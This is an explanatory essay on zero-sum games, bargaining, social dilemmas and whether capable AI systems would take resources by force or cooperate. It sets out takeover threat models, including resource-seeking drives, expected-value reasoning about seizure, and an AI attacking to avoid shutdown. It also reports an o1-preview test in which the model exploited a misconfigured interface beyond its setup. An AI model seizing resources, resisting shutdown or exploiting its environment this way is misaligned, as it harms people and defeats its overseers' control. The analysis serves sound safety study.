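# Zero-sum competition for finite resources, and whether more capable AI systems can replace it with cooperation

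## What makes a contest over resources zero-sum

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a zero-sum game is one in which each player can gain only what another loses. Chess and poker are standard examples. In ordinary speech, people use the phrase more loosely for nearly any competition over something finite, such as land, water, market share, or seats in a parliament. The mathematics does not imply that two parties who want the same limited thing are opposed in every respect, but the looser use encourages people to conclude that they are, and that the only open question is which of them is stronger.

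What to expect of artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on whether that conclusion holds. Companies and states already compete for chips, energy and money, and AI systems that act on someone's behalf may come to compete for the same things. Some writers expect more capable systems to settle such contests by agreement, since a fight wastes part of what the parties are fighting over. Others expect them to take what they can. Three questions are often confused in this disagreement: whether the parties could reach a settlement that all of them prefer to fighting, whether they do reach one, and who loses out when they do. The definition of a zero-sum game helps answer only the first.

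### Resources and payoffs

In the technical sense, a game consists of players, the courses of action (strategies) open to each of them, and a payoff, or utility, for each player under every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. *Zero-Sum Games* (Bacharach, 2018) defines the two-player case with a matrix. When player A's strategy i meets player B's strategy j, A receives u(i,j) and B receives v(i,j), and the game is zero-sum if u(i,j) + v(i,j) = 0 in every cell. The two players then rank all the outcomes in exactly opposite orders, so there is, in Bacharach's words, "nothing for them to cooperate about". If both players prefer even one possible outcome to another, the game is not zero-sum.

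If two players' payoffs add up to 100 in every outcome, subtracting 50 from each player's payoffs makes them add up to zero without changing either player's preferences, so theorists treat constant-sum and zero-sum games as equivalent. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number also preserves that player's preferences, but it breaks the constant sum. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) therefore distinguishes constant-sum games, which become zero-sum after a shift, from strictly competitive games, which may need a shift and a rescaling. In *zero sum is a misnomer*, Demski objects to the name itself, because adding one player's utility to another's requires an extra assumption about how the two scales compare. Demski would rather call these games "completely adversarial". In such a game, no outcome is a Pareto improvement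 on any other, that is, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

Suppose two agents, A and B, must divide 100 units of computing power. To begin with, each values every unit equally and cares about nothing else, so its payoff is the number of units it receives. If A gets x, B gets 100 − x, and the payoffs add up to 100 however they divide the stock. Moving from 50–50 to 70–30 gives A 20 and takes 20 from B. Moving from one division of the whole stock to another is never a Pareto improvement (economists call these divisions efficient), and as long as the agents can only choose among them, the contest is zero-sum. It stays strictly competitive if B has more urgent work and values each unit at 3. The payoffs then add up to x + 3(100 − x), which changes with x, but dividing B's payoffs by 3 makes the sum constant again.

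Game theorists assumed for decades that any two-player game in which the players' preferences are purely opposed is equivalent to a zero-sum game. In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) trace this claim to Luce and Raiffa in 1957 and prove a general version. They call a game adversarial if, whenever one player likes outcome X at least as much as outcome Y, the other player likes X no more than Y. If players can randomise and judge a gamble by its average payoff, a game between A and B is adversarial exactly when B's payoff equals −α times A's payoff plus β, for some positive α and some constant β. On a graph of B's payoff against A's, all the possible outcomes then lie on a downward-sloping straight line.

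The proviso about gambles matters because agents dividing a finite stock can share an interest in avoiding risk. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each agent's payoff is the square root of the number of units it receives, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. An even split gives each agent about 7.1, for a total of about 14.1, while giving everything to one agent yields a total of 10. The total payoff therefore varies even though the stock is fixed. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes a similar observation with logarithmic payoffs, and adds that the parties' interests remain directly opposed. That is correct for any two definite divisions, since more for A is still less for B. But if the alternative to an even split is a coin toss for the whole stock, both agents prefer the split, because the toss gives each an expected payoff of 5. This example illustrates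 a warning in a footnote by Khan and colleagues that opposition over sure outcomes does not in general carry over to randomised ones.

### What a fight does to the sum

Suppose the two agents who value every unit equally can either divide the 100 units or fight over them. A fight destroys 20 units, and the winner takes the remaining 80. If the agents are evenly matched, each gets 40 on average from fighting.

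| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 50–50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Split 55–45 | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Split 70–30 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Fight (average) | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Both agents prefer any division that leaves each with more than 40 units to fighting, so they could agree on any split between 40–60 and 60–40. Theorists call this set of divisions the bargaining range. Unequal strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win seven times in ten, the fight is worth 56 to A and 24 to B, and both agents prefer any division that gives A between 56 and 76. The range is 20 units wide in both cases because the fight would destroy 20 units. No rescaling can make this game zero-sum, because the outcome of the fight lies below the line on which the settlements lie.

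A and B are still opposed, though, since A wants 55–45 and B wants 45–55. In *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games*, Nisan (2020) distinguishes surplus, meaning how close an outcome comes to the best the parties could jointly achieve, from allocation, meaning which of them the outcome favours. A dispute can be mostly about either one. In a comment on Nisan's post, Demski suggests that people who focus mainly on allocation tend to think that all the available outcomes are already near the efficient frontier, and therefore that the game is nearly zero-sum.

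*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) starts from the idea that conflict and common interest can exist in the same situation. Schelling treats pure conflict as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination and "otherwise not even in war". If the parties can avoid a mutually damaging war, limit it, or use the threat of it without carrying it out, they are bargaining. For Schelling, winning means doing well by one's own values, which need not mean doing better than the adversary. In a later preface, he recalls that John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, told him he had never grasped the idea before reading the book. Strachey had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had supposed that they could always be separated.

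### Gains from a fixed stock

Avoiding waste is one source of common interest. Two others exist even when nobody threatens to fight and the stock cannot grow.

A contest over a fixed stock of resources may not be zero-sum if the agents want different things. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2025) gives an example in which two people, Bill and Rose, each own a cap in the colour that the other wants. Swapping caps makes them both better off, although the number of caps stays the same. The computing example works the same way if the 100 units come in two kinds. Suppose A holds 50 fast processors but its work needs memory, while B holds 50 machines with large memories but its work needs speed. Each agent values a unit of the right kind at 1.5 and a unit of the wrong kind at 0.5. If both keep what they have, each has a payoff of 25. If they exchange, each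 has 75, so the total payoff triples with the same hardware.

Alternatively, one stock may serve both agents. Suppose each wants to train a weather model, which takes 80 units. The stock is too small for two training runs, but the agents can train one model, each use a copy, and have 20 units left over. Economists call a good non-rivalrous when one party's use of it leaves as much for others, and much of what computing power produces is non-rivalrous. The units themselves are still rivalrous, so whether the agents are in opposition depends on whether they want the units or what the units produce.

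### Where the opposition returns

These escapes rest on an assumption about what the agents value, and a different assumption can close all of them.

If each agent cares only about its lead, meaning its own units minus the other's, the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, including fights. A 50–50 split gives each agent a lead of 0. A fight between equals gives each an even chance of being 80 ahead or 80 behind, which also averages 0. The 20 units that the fight destroys no longer count as a loss to either side, and no settlement is better for both than fighting. The same holds if payoff depends on rank or on an agent's percentage of whatever survives. It also holds for what economists call positional goods, whose value lies in having more than others.

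Intermediate cases arise when each agent is partly spiteful, subtracting from its payoff some fraction s of what the other receives. When s = 0, the evenly matched agents can, as before, agree on any split that gives A between 40 and 60 units. When s = 0.5, a fight is worth 20 to each and neither will accept less than about 46.7 units, so the range for A shrinks to between 46.7 and 53.3. When s = 1, only the even split remains, and neither agent prefers it to a fight. A moderate dislike of the other side's success therefore narrows the scope for settlement, which disappears only when each agent minds the other's gain as much as it enjoys its own.

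A third way the contest can become zero-sum again is if the prize cannot be shared. Suppose the agents want their own weather models for purposes that rule out copying, and an agent with 80 units gets everything it wants while an agent with 79 gets nothing. An even split is then useless to both. A fight leaves exactly 80 units for the winner, so it destroys nothing that either agent cares about. The AI safety textbook section *Conflict* lists such indivisible stakes among the factors that promote conflict over negotiation. But if the fight destroyed 21 units, neither agent would get what it wants, and both would do better to toss a coin for the whole stock, since a lottery can divide the chance of winning even when the prize is indivisible. For this to work, both agents must see the same coin, as Nisan points out in the discussion of his post, and the loser must then hand over the stock.

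With three or more parties, unlike with two, a constant total does not rule out cooperation, because some players can cooperate against the rest. If three agents would otherwise get a third of the 100 units each, two of them can agree to take 50 apiece and leave the other with nothing. The total is still 100, but both of them gain. Demski notes that any two-player game, however harmonious, can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player whose payoff is the negative of the other two's combined payoff. So even when two agents find an agreement they both prefer, it may harm others.

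### Social dilemmas

The 100-unit example leaves room for agreement, so a better outcome exists, but the agents may not reach it. The standard way to predict what agents will do when each chooses for itself is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and in some games every agent would prefer a different outcome.

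A social dilemma is a situation in which each party is tempted, by greed or fear, away from the cooperation that would leave all better off. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the usual formal version for two players who can each cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe the game. R is the reward each receives when both cooperate and P the punishment when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma if

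- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that it also beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that it beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited;
- and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Three games meet these conditions in different ways. In each table A's payoff comes first.

The Prisoner's Dilemma combines greed and fear. Its name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers two prisoners, in separate cells, leniency for confessing.

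| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would get more from mutual cooperation.

Chicken has greed without fear. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face.

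| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to hold course if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other holds course. Two equilibria involve no randomness. Each has one winner, and the drivers disagree about which they want. In a third equilibrium, each driver randomly holds course half the time, so they crash in one encounter out of four.

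In the Stag Hunt, players may defect out of fear but not greed. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither hunter has a reason to desert a partner who stays. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a hunter who doubts the other may hunt the hare instead.

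The 100-unit contest becomes one of these games when the agents must act on a settlement. Suppose they have agreed on 50–50, and each can either respect the split or try to seize everything. An agent that seizes while the other holds back gets all 100 units, and if both try, they fight. Then T = 100, R = 50, P = 40 and S = 0, which is the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is a borderline case of the formal definition because 2R equals T + S instead of exceeding it. An unresisted seizure destroys nothing, so two agents that took turns seizing everything would do as well on average as two that always shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a weaker condition that allows this tie, and the strict condition would also hold if seizing destroyed even one unit. The exchange of processors for memory meets the strict condition. An agent that receives the other's machines and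 keeps its own has a payoff of 100, an honest exchange yields 75 each, no exchange yields 25 each, and an agent that gives and gets nothing back has 0, so both agents gain from trading but each would gain more by cheating.

### Why the remedies differ

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can't gain by cooperating, because any deal that benefits one player harms the other. A sensible player assumes the opponent will do its worst and chooses the strategy whose worst result is least bad, a rule called maximin. Both players can gain only if the game itself changes, through a different prize or a new option that both prefer.

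Maximin works badly in a social dilemma. In the Stag Hunt above, the worst payoff from cooperating is 0 and the worst from defecting is 1, so two hunters who follow maximin both defect and get 1 each, when cooperating would have given them 4 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule makes sense for a player whose opponent is trying to minimise their score, but a stag hunter's partner may be happy to see them do well. Demski considers this the most common error that the phrase "zero-sum" produces: people hear it applied to a limited resource and start reasoning as if every gain for the other side were a loss for them.

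The three dilemmas also call for different remedies. Reassurance may be enough in a Stag Hunt, because a hunter who trusts the other to cooperate wants to cooperate too. It fails in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent has even more to gain by seizing if it is certain its partner will share. Cooperation then requires changing the payoffs through penalties, enforcement or the prospect of meeting again. If an outside authority fined a lone seizer 60 units, T (the payoff for seizing alone) in the 100-unit contest would drop from 100 to 40, below the 50 that comes from sharing, and the agents would face a Stag Hunt. In Chicken, the agents have a different problem, which is deciding who gives way. The contest would become Chicken if a fight destroyed the entire stock and also damaged both agents, because losing everything peacefully would then be better than fighting.

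A finite resource does not by itself determine what kind of game its claimants are in, and people disagree about what capable AI systems will value, what they will lose in a fight, and whether they can rely on each other's promises. One view is that capable agents will take what they can, because an agent strong enough to win with few losses gains more from seizing a resource than from sharing it. Another, which Drexler defends, is that AI could expand the total so much that a fair share would satisfy nearly everyone and a larger one would not be worth the risk of conflict. A third, which *Conflict* outlines, is that intelligent agents can still fail to reach a settlement that would suit them all, because they hide what they know, cannot commit to a bargain, or want something that cannot be divided.

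## The case that capable agents will take resources by force

The argument that capable agents will take what they can applies even to agents that are not hostile. The standard example, which Econlib (2016) quotes in a critic's reply, is a machine that cares only about making paperclips. It does not hate people, but they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer paperclips.

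People who hold this view usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an agent that keeps pursuing its goal keeps wanting more of them. If the agent is much stronger than the present owner, it may lose less by taking them than by buying them. And if it doesn't care about the owner, it has no other reason to hold back. Much of the disagreement is about whether the agent would lose less by using force, and whether it would be indifferent to the owner.

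### Why resources help with almost any goal

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same few instrumental goals. For example, a machine that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips can both use more energy.

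A modest goal may not limit the resources an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be certain that all 32 meet the specification, so it can use more resources to check them, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will carry on as long as it has no better use for the resources. An agent that needed only a 99 per cent chance of success could stop, but one easy way for it to reach 99 per cent might be to build a powerful helper that doesn't stop using resources.

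Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this reasoning into a mathematical model. The universe consists of n regions, each in some state, and a single agent chooses an action in every region at every step. Some actions use up resources and some produce them, and the agent can spend in one region what it gathers in another. Its payoff is a sum over the final states of the regions:

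U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region ends in.

Suppose people live in region i and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Let u be the best payoff the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose also that it can extract resources from region i by steps that return at least as much as they use, as a solar panel eventually generates the energy that went into making it, and that these resources would raise its payoff elsewhere above u. Then every optimal plan extracts something from region i, because a plan that leaves the region alone earns at most u elsewhere, and the region itself contributes the same amount to the payoff either way.

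Another theorem extends this result to an agent that cares a little about the region. Δuᵢ is the most that the state of region i can change the agent's payoff. The result still holds if the extracted resources raise the agent's payoff elsewhere by more than Δuᵢ. If the agent can get 1,000 elsewhere without the region's resources and 1,090 with them, a Δuᵢ of 50 does not protect the region. With a Δuᵢ of 100, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the region alone.

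An agent can also care about a region without caring what its inhabitants want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X, or it can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, and enough 0s remain elsewhere for it to change into 1s, it burns every cell in the region or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it leaves at most one 0 there, and every other cell ends up as a 1 or an X. Inhabitants who liked the original pattern lose it in both cases.

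The model assumes that the agent foresees the results of its actions and always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. It also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent threats to the agent only crudely. Other agents appear only as parts of the environment whose behaviour the agent can predict. Most importantly, the theorems are about extracting resources, which an agent can do by trading. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, it will trade for as long as trade brings in more than force or other means would. The conclusion that it will use force therefore needs the further premise that force brings in more than trade.

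The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the pull towards resources is so general. He supposes that an agent's desires are random, works out what decision theory implies about its choices, and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition. One critic objects that his models contain no action resembling the acquisition of resources, so they cannot show that agents would pass it up. The disagreement is about how common it is for resources to help an agent. The theorems start from a case where resources do help, so the disagreement doesn't affect them.

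### Competition and selection

Even if most agents sought only modest resources, most resources might end up with those that sought more. Suppose two agents start with 10 units each. One seeks no more, and the other reinvests and grows its holdings by 10 per cent a year. After 50 years the second agent has about 1,174 units, more than 99 per cent of the total, though neither has changed its goals. If developers then copy the more successful agent, its drive to accumulate will spread through the population.

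*On Eating the Sun* applies this to the Sun, the largest stock of energy within four light-years. If several agents compete for control, having more machines gives each an advantage, so each has a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly. The essay predicts much the same outcome under a coordinated regime that acts as a single agent, although it might be more careful about decisions that are hard to reverse. The essay estimates that most of the Sun will be gone within the next 10,000 years.

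Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would be disastrous by default, thinks developers themselves select against AIs with modest aims. If a company built an AI that retired to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training a system to solve harder problems makes it more tenacious. His example is a security test of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which the program the model had to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce unexpected persistence, but weak evidence about resource acquisition, because the model used what it found only to finish its assigned task.

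Selection can also favour agents that acquire resources without favouring those that seize them. An agent can grow by trading, by inventing better methods, or by reaching resources that nobody owns. Competition favours force only where it gains an agent more than these alternatives would. An agent that loses a fifth of everything it takes to the fighting will fall behind a rival that gets the same resources by agreement.

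### The sunlight argument

In 2024, Yudkowsky argued against those who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, known as a Dyson shell, would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose wealth he gives as $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same fraction. Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger who asks, because the fact that he can easily afford it doesn't give him a reason to do so.

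The argument supports only the narrow conclusion that abundance alone does not protect the Earth. An agent that collects all the sunlight has slightly more for its own purposes than one that lets some reach the Earth, so it will let that light through only if it values something there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point about energy on the ground. An average square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds around another 100 million joules. Someone who expects an AI to ignore this energy has to show that the AI would lose more than it gained by collecting it. Pointing to larger supplies elsewhere is not enough, since the AI can collect both.

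Critics have objected to the comparison with Arnault because people would be asking to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift. A closer parallel might be a founder whose company made $77 a year until Arnault took it over, and who asks him to pay that sum as a pension. Many rich people would probably agree out of sympathy, fairness, or concern for their reputation, but Yudkowsky claims that wealth does not supply any of these motives.

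### Comparative advantage and its limits

Perhaps people could pay for their sunlight. The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to think that a weaker party always has something to sell. In David Ricardo's original example, England needs 100 hours of labour to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Portugal is better at both. If each country makes one unit of each good, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth and Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, both consume as much as before, but England works only 200 hours and Portugal 160.

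Trade helps Portugal because making cloth takes time it could spend making wine. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the same reasoning to radiologists. Computing power used for a radiologist's judgement-heavy tasks could diagnose thousands of scans instead, so it makes sense to leave those tasks to the radiologist.

But Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage compares trade with isolation. Either country can refuse to trade and still have its land, its workers and everything they produce. Ricardo implicitly assumes that each side keeps what it owns, including control over its own labour. Yudkowsky's counterexamples are cases where that assumption fails. Comparative advantage did not stop people from sending horses to glue factories once they had cars, and it did not guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

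Suppose a weaker party makes 10 units a year from a plot of land on which a stronger party could make 100. If the stronger party trades for the plot's produce, it can get at most the entire harvest of 10, and it has to give something in return. If it seizes the plot, it gets 100 minus whatever it loses in the seizure. It therefore does better by seizing the plot whenever it would lose less than about 90 in doing so.

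This calculation assumes that the land is not for sale. If the stronger party can rent the plot for 10 units, the weaker party is no worse off, and the stronger one keeps 90. The stronger party gains more by seizing the plot than by renting it only if seizure costs less than 10 units.

| What the stronger party does | Stronger party gains | Weaker party has |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the whole harvest | less than 10 | at least 10 |
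| Rents the plot for 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Seizes the plot at a cost of 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Seizes the plot at a cost of 4 | 96 | 0 |

A large productivity gap is therefore a weaker argument for force than it first appears, because it also makes the land worth buying. But this does not help an owner who can barely resist. If seizing the plot would cost the stronger party 4 units, it will pay at most 4 to buy it. The owner would rather accept 4 than lose the plot for nothing, so a deal is still possible, but an owner who needs 10 units to live on will not survive it. The discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* acknowledges that settlers bought large tracts of the United States from native tribes, but describes this trade as very minor compared with the theft.

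People who have only their labour to sell may also be unable to earn a living even if nobody uses force. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or wages above what people need to live. For example, we still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* considers people and AI systems competing for a scarce resource such as energy. If AI systems can do so much with a unit of energy that they bid its price above what people earn, people cannot buy enough of it. Someone who owns a power station gains from the same rise in price, so people in that case are protected by secure property, which the trade theorem assumes they have.

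### The cost and risk of seizure

The argument so far depends on how much an agent would lose by taking something by force, and a failed attempt could leave it much worse off. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that could plausibly threaten humanity but could not be confident of success. Lower odds of success weaken such a system's motive to attempt a takeover, because it has to weigh what it expects from conflict against what it expects from cooperation.

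Suppose an AI controls 1,000 units of a resource and could try to seize another 100. It has a 90 per cent chance of success, but if it fails it loses everything. The attempt is worth 0.9 × 1,100 = 990 units on average, and doing nothing is worth 1,000, so the AI does better by not trying. The attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above about 91 per cent. If the AI's payoff were the square root of what it holds, which makes it averse to risk, the chance would have to be more than 95 per cent.

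Those who expect force reply that a deterrent that works on one generation of systems may not work on the next, because greater capability improves the odds of success and reduces what the attacker stands to lose. They add that doing nothing may also be dangerous. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* describes an AI that could be rewritten or shut down at any moment, and suggests that this threat might push even a young system into acting prematurely. If the AI in the example has an 80 per cent chance of being shut down while it waits, waiting is worth only 200, while the attempt is still worth 990. The ability to switch a system off is a safeguard, but it may also give the system a motive to attack. People could weaken that motive by promising to leave the system running, if it had reason to believe them.

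### Slight concern for the weak

If sparing the Earth means giving up one part in 2.2 billion of its energy, an AI would need to care only a little about people to do so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI systems might well care that much. Keeping people alive could take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In the formal model, the smaller the gain from extraction, the smaller the Δuᵢ that can outweigh it. Competition would also do little to weed out such a mild preference, since an agent that gives up one part in 2.2 billion of its energy hardly falls behind its rivals.

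I do not see how the sunlight argument alone defeats this reply, because that argument is about agents that do not care at all.

 

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people would spare them even if the solar system were small. He says the difficulty is making it care, which he thinks current training methods cannot do.

However, keeping people alive may require an AI to give up more than sunlight. If it also wanted the Earth's matter, it would have to give up a planet's worth of material or build people somewhere else to live. An AI could prefer that people survive, other things being equal, and still be unwilling to do either.

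An AI's slight concern for people could also take a form that they would hate. An AI that valued some feature of human thought might fill the planet with machines that reproduce only that feature. Others object that if training can leave an AI with a faint wish to protect weak creatures, it can equally leave it with a faint enjoyment of power over them. Christiano aimed his argument only at the claim that an AI would care too little to keep people alive, so it counts more against extinction than against domination or mistreatment.

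### Coexistence in nature and history

Unequal rivals often live side by side, and critics of the case for force infer from this that greater capability need not make catastrophe more likely, because it makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as eradication. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and ignore most plankton. Criminal gangs and large companies usually find it cheaper to look for new markets than to destroy each other.

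Capability may even remove one obstacle to trade, the inability to communicate. The discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* includes the idea of offering mosquitoes stored blood in exchange for never biting humans again. Both species would gain, but we can't communicate the offer to mosquitoes. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so our failure to trade with insects may be a poor guide to how AI systems would treat us.

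The trouble with these examples is that in most of them the stronger party has little use for what the weaker one occupies. People ignore plankton, but they clear rainforests, and the animals that live there die even though nobody wishes them harm. Counting only present-day relationships also leaves out the species and peoples that did not survive contact with a stronger rival. Small human groups have often protected themselves by inflicting far more damage than their size would suggest, but that protection shrinks as the power gap grows.

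### One dominant agent or several

Resources are useful to an agent with or without rivals, but whether it would take them by force depends much more on the balance of power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw their starkest conclusion about an agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it. They concede that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people as long as the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Bostrom qualifies his own thesis in a similar way, noting that other powerful agents complicate the reasons for unlimited acquisition in ways we do not fully understand.

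Agents of roughly equal strength may still race for anything that nobody owns. They have much less reason to attack each other, since each would lose heavily for an uncertain gain. But they can fail to reach a settlement for other reasons, such as a coming shift in power.

It is less clear whether peace among equals also protects a weaker third party. An AI might spare the people who built it to protect its reputation, since destroying them would show other powerful agents, including any it might meet later, how it treats those who have helped it. Sparing them would make it look trustworthy while giving up little. But other agents may see a difference between betraying a partner who can retaliate and robbing someone who can't, in which case destroying its builders would hardly hurt the AI's reputation among them.

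Two powerful agents may also agree to seize a resource together and share it. If they can take the 100-unit plot at a total cost of 4, each gets 48 units and the owner gets nothing. The owner is safer if one of them has its own reason to object, perhaps because it buys the harvest, fears being the next target, or doesn't want its rival to grow. Suppose its opposition raises the cost of seizure from 4 units to 15. The other agent would then get 85 units by force and 90 by renting the plot for 10, so it rents, and the owner keeps its income though it is no stronger than before.

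## The case that abundance makes conflict not worth its cost

An agent strong enough to take a resource by force may still hold back if it expects to have plenty without fighting. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in an August 2024 essay of the same name in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. His argument concerns people, companies and states that could do each other serious harm. It does not require a strong party to overlook what it could take from a weak one, unlike the claim that a superintelligence would leave the Earth its sunlight because the solar system has so much more. Drexler accepts that dividing any given total is zero-sum. But if AI is about to multiply the total, each party can expect to become vastly richer by agreement. A bigger share would add comparatively little, and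 a fight would put the whole gain at risk.

### Half or nine-tenths

Suppose A and B each hold 0.5 units of a resource, and new technology will raise the total from 1 unit to 1,000. Drexler measures a party's payoff by the logarithm of what it holds. In base 2, each doubling adds one point, so a party that goes from 0.5 units to x units gains log₂(x/0.5) points.

If the parties share the new total equally, each has 500 units and gains log₂(1,000), or 9.97 points. If A takes 90 per cent, it has 900 units and gains log₂(1,800), or 10.81 points. The extra 400 units are worth 0.85 points to A, less than the 1 point it gains from first doubling its original half unit.

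Suppose A can either accept half or try to grab 90 per cent, and gains nothing if the grab fails. If its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth p × 10.81 points on average, which exceeds the 9.97 points from accepting half only when p is above about 92 per cent. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows how fast the technology will advance, what rivals have developed in secret, or how a conflict between AI systems would turn out.

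The calculation gives a very different answer when the total grows less.

| Total after growth | A's gain from half | A's gain from 90% | B's gain if left with 10% | Risk of failure at which grabbing stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.85 | −2.32 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 | 59% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.81 | 7.64 | 8% |

With no growth, A loses nothing if a grab fails, so it might as well try. Growth of 50 per cent still leaves A with a strong motive to grab, and a successful grab would leave B much poorer than it began. That much growth would take about 12 years at 3.5 per cent a year, the rate Drexler gives as typical of the world economy. After a thousandfold expansion, even a party left with a tenth of the total has 200 times its original holding. Drexler calls outcomes "Paretotopian" if almost everyone is better off than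 today and almost nobody is worse off.

### What the growth puts at stake

In every row of the table, 90 per cent of the total is worth 0.85 points more to A than half of it, because 90 per cent is 1.8 times half and log₂(1.8) = 0.85. On a logarithmic scale, A therefore wants the larger share of 1,000 units as much as it wants the larger share of 1 unit. Growth helps only because A has to weigh that gain against the 9.97 points it would lose if the grab failed.

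Drexler partly concedes this in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He compares a person who has $100,000 a year and might get $200,000 with the same person choosing between $100 million and $200 million. On a logarithmic scale the two doublings have equal value, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone judges it, and that his argument requires decision-makers to face the whole expansion as "in effect a single-step decision".

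That condition matters a great deal. Suppose the same thousandfold growth arrives as ten doublings, and A decides afresh before each one. An equal share of the next doubling gains A 1 point, while a 90 per cent share gains it 1.85. If A loses only that doubling when a grab fails, trying is worthwhile until the risk of failure passes 46 per cent. If A decides every year and the economy grows by 3.5 per cent a year, that threshold rises to 94 per cent. A government that plans only one year ahead therefore has almost the same motive to grab as it would without growth.

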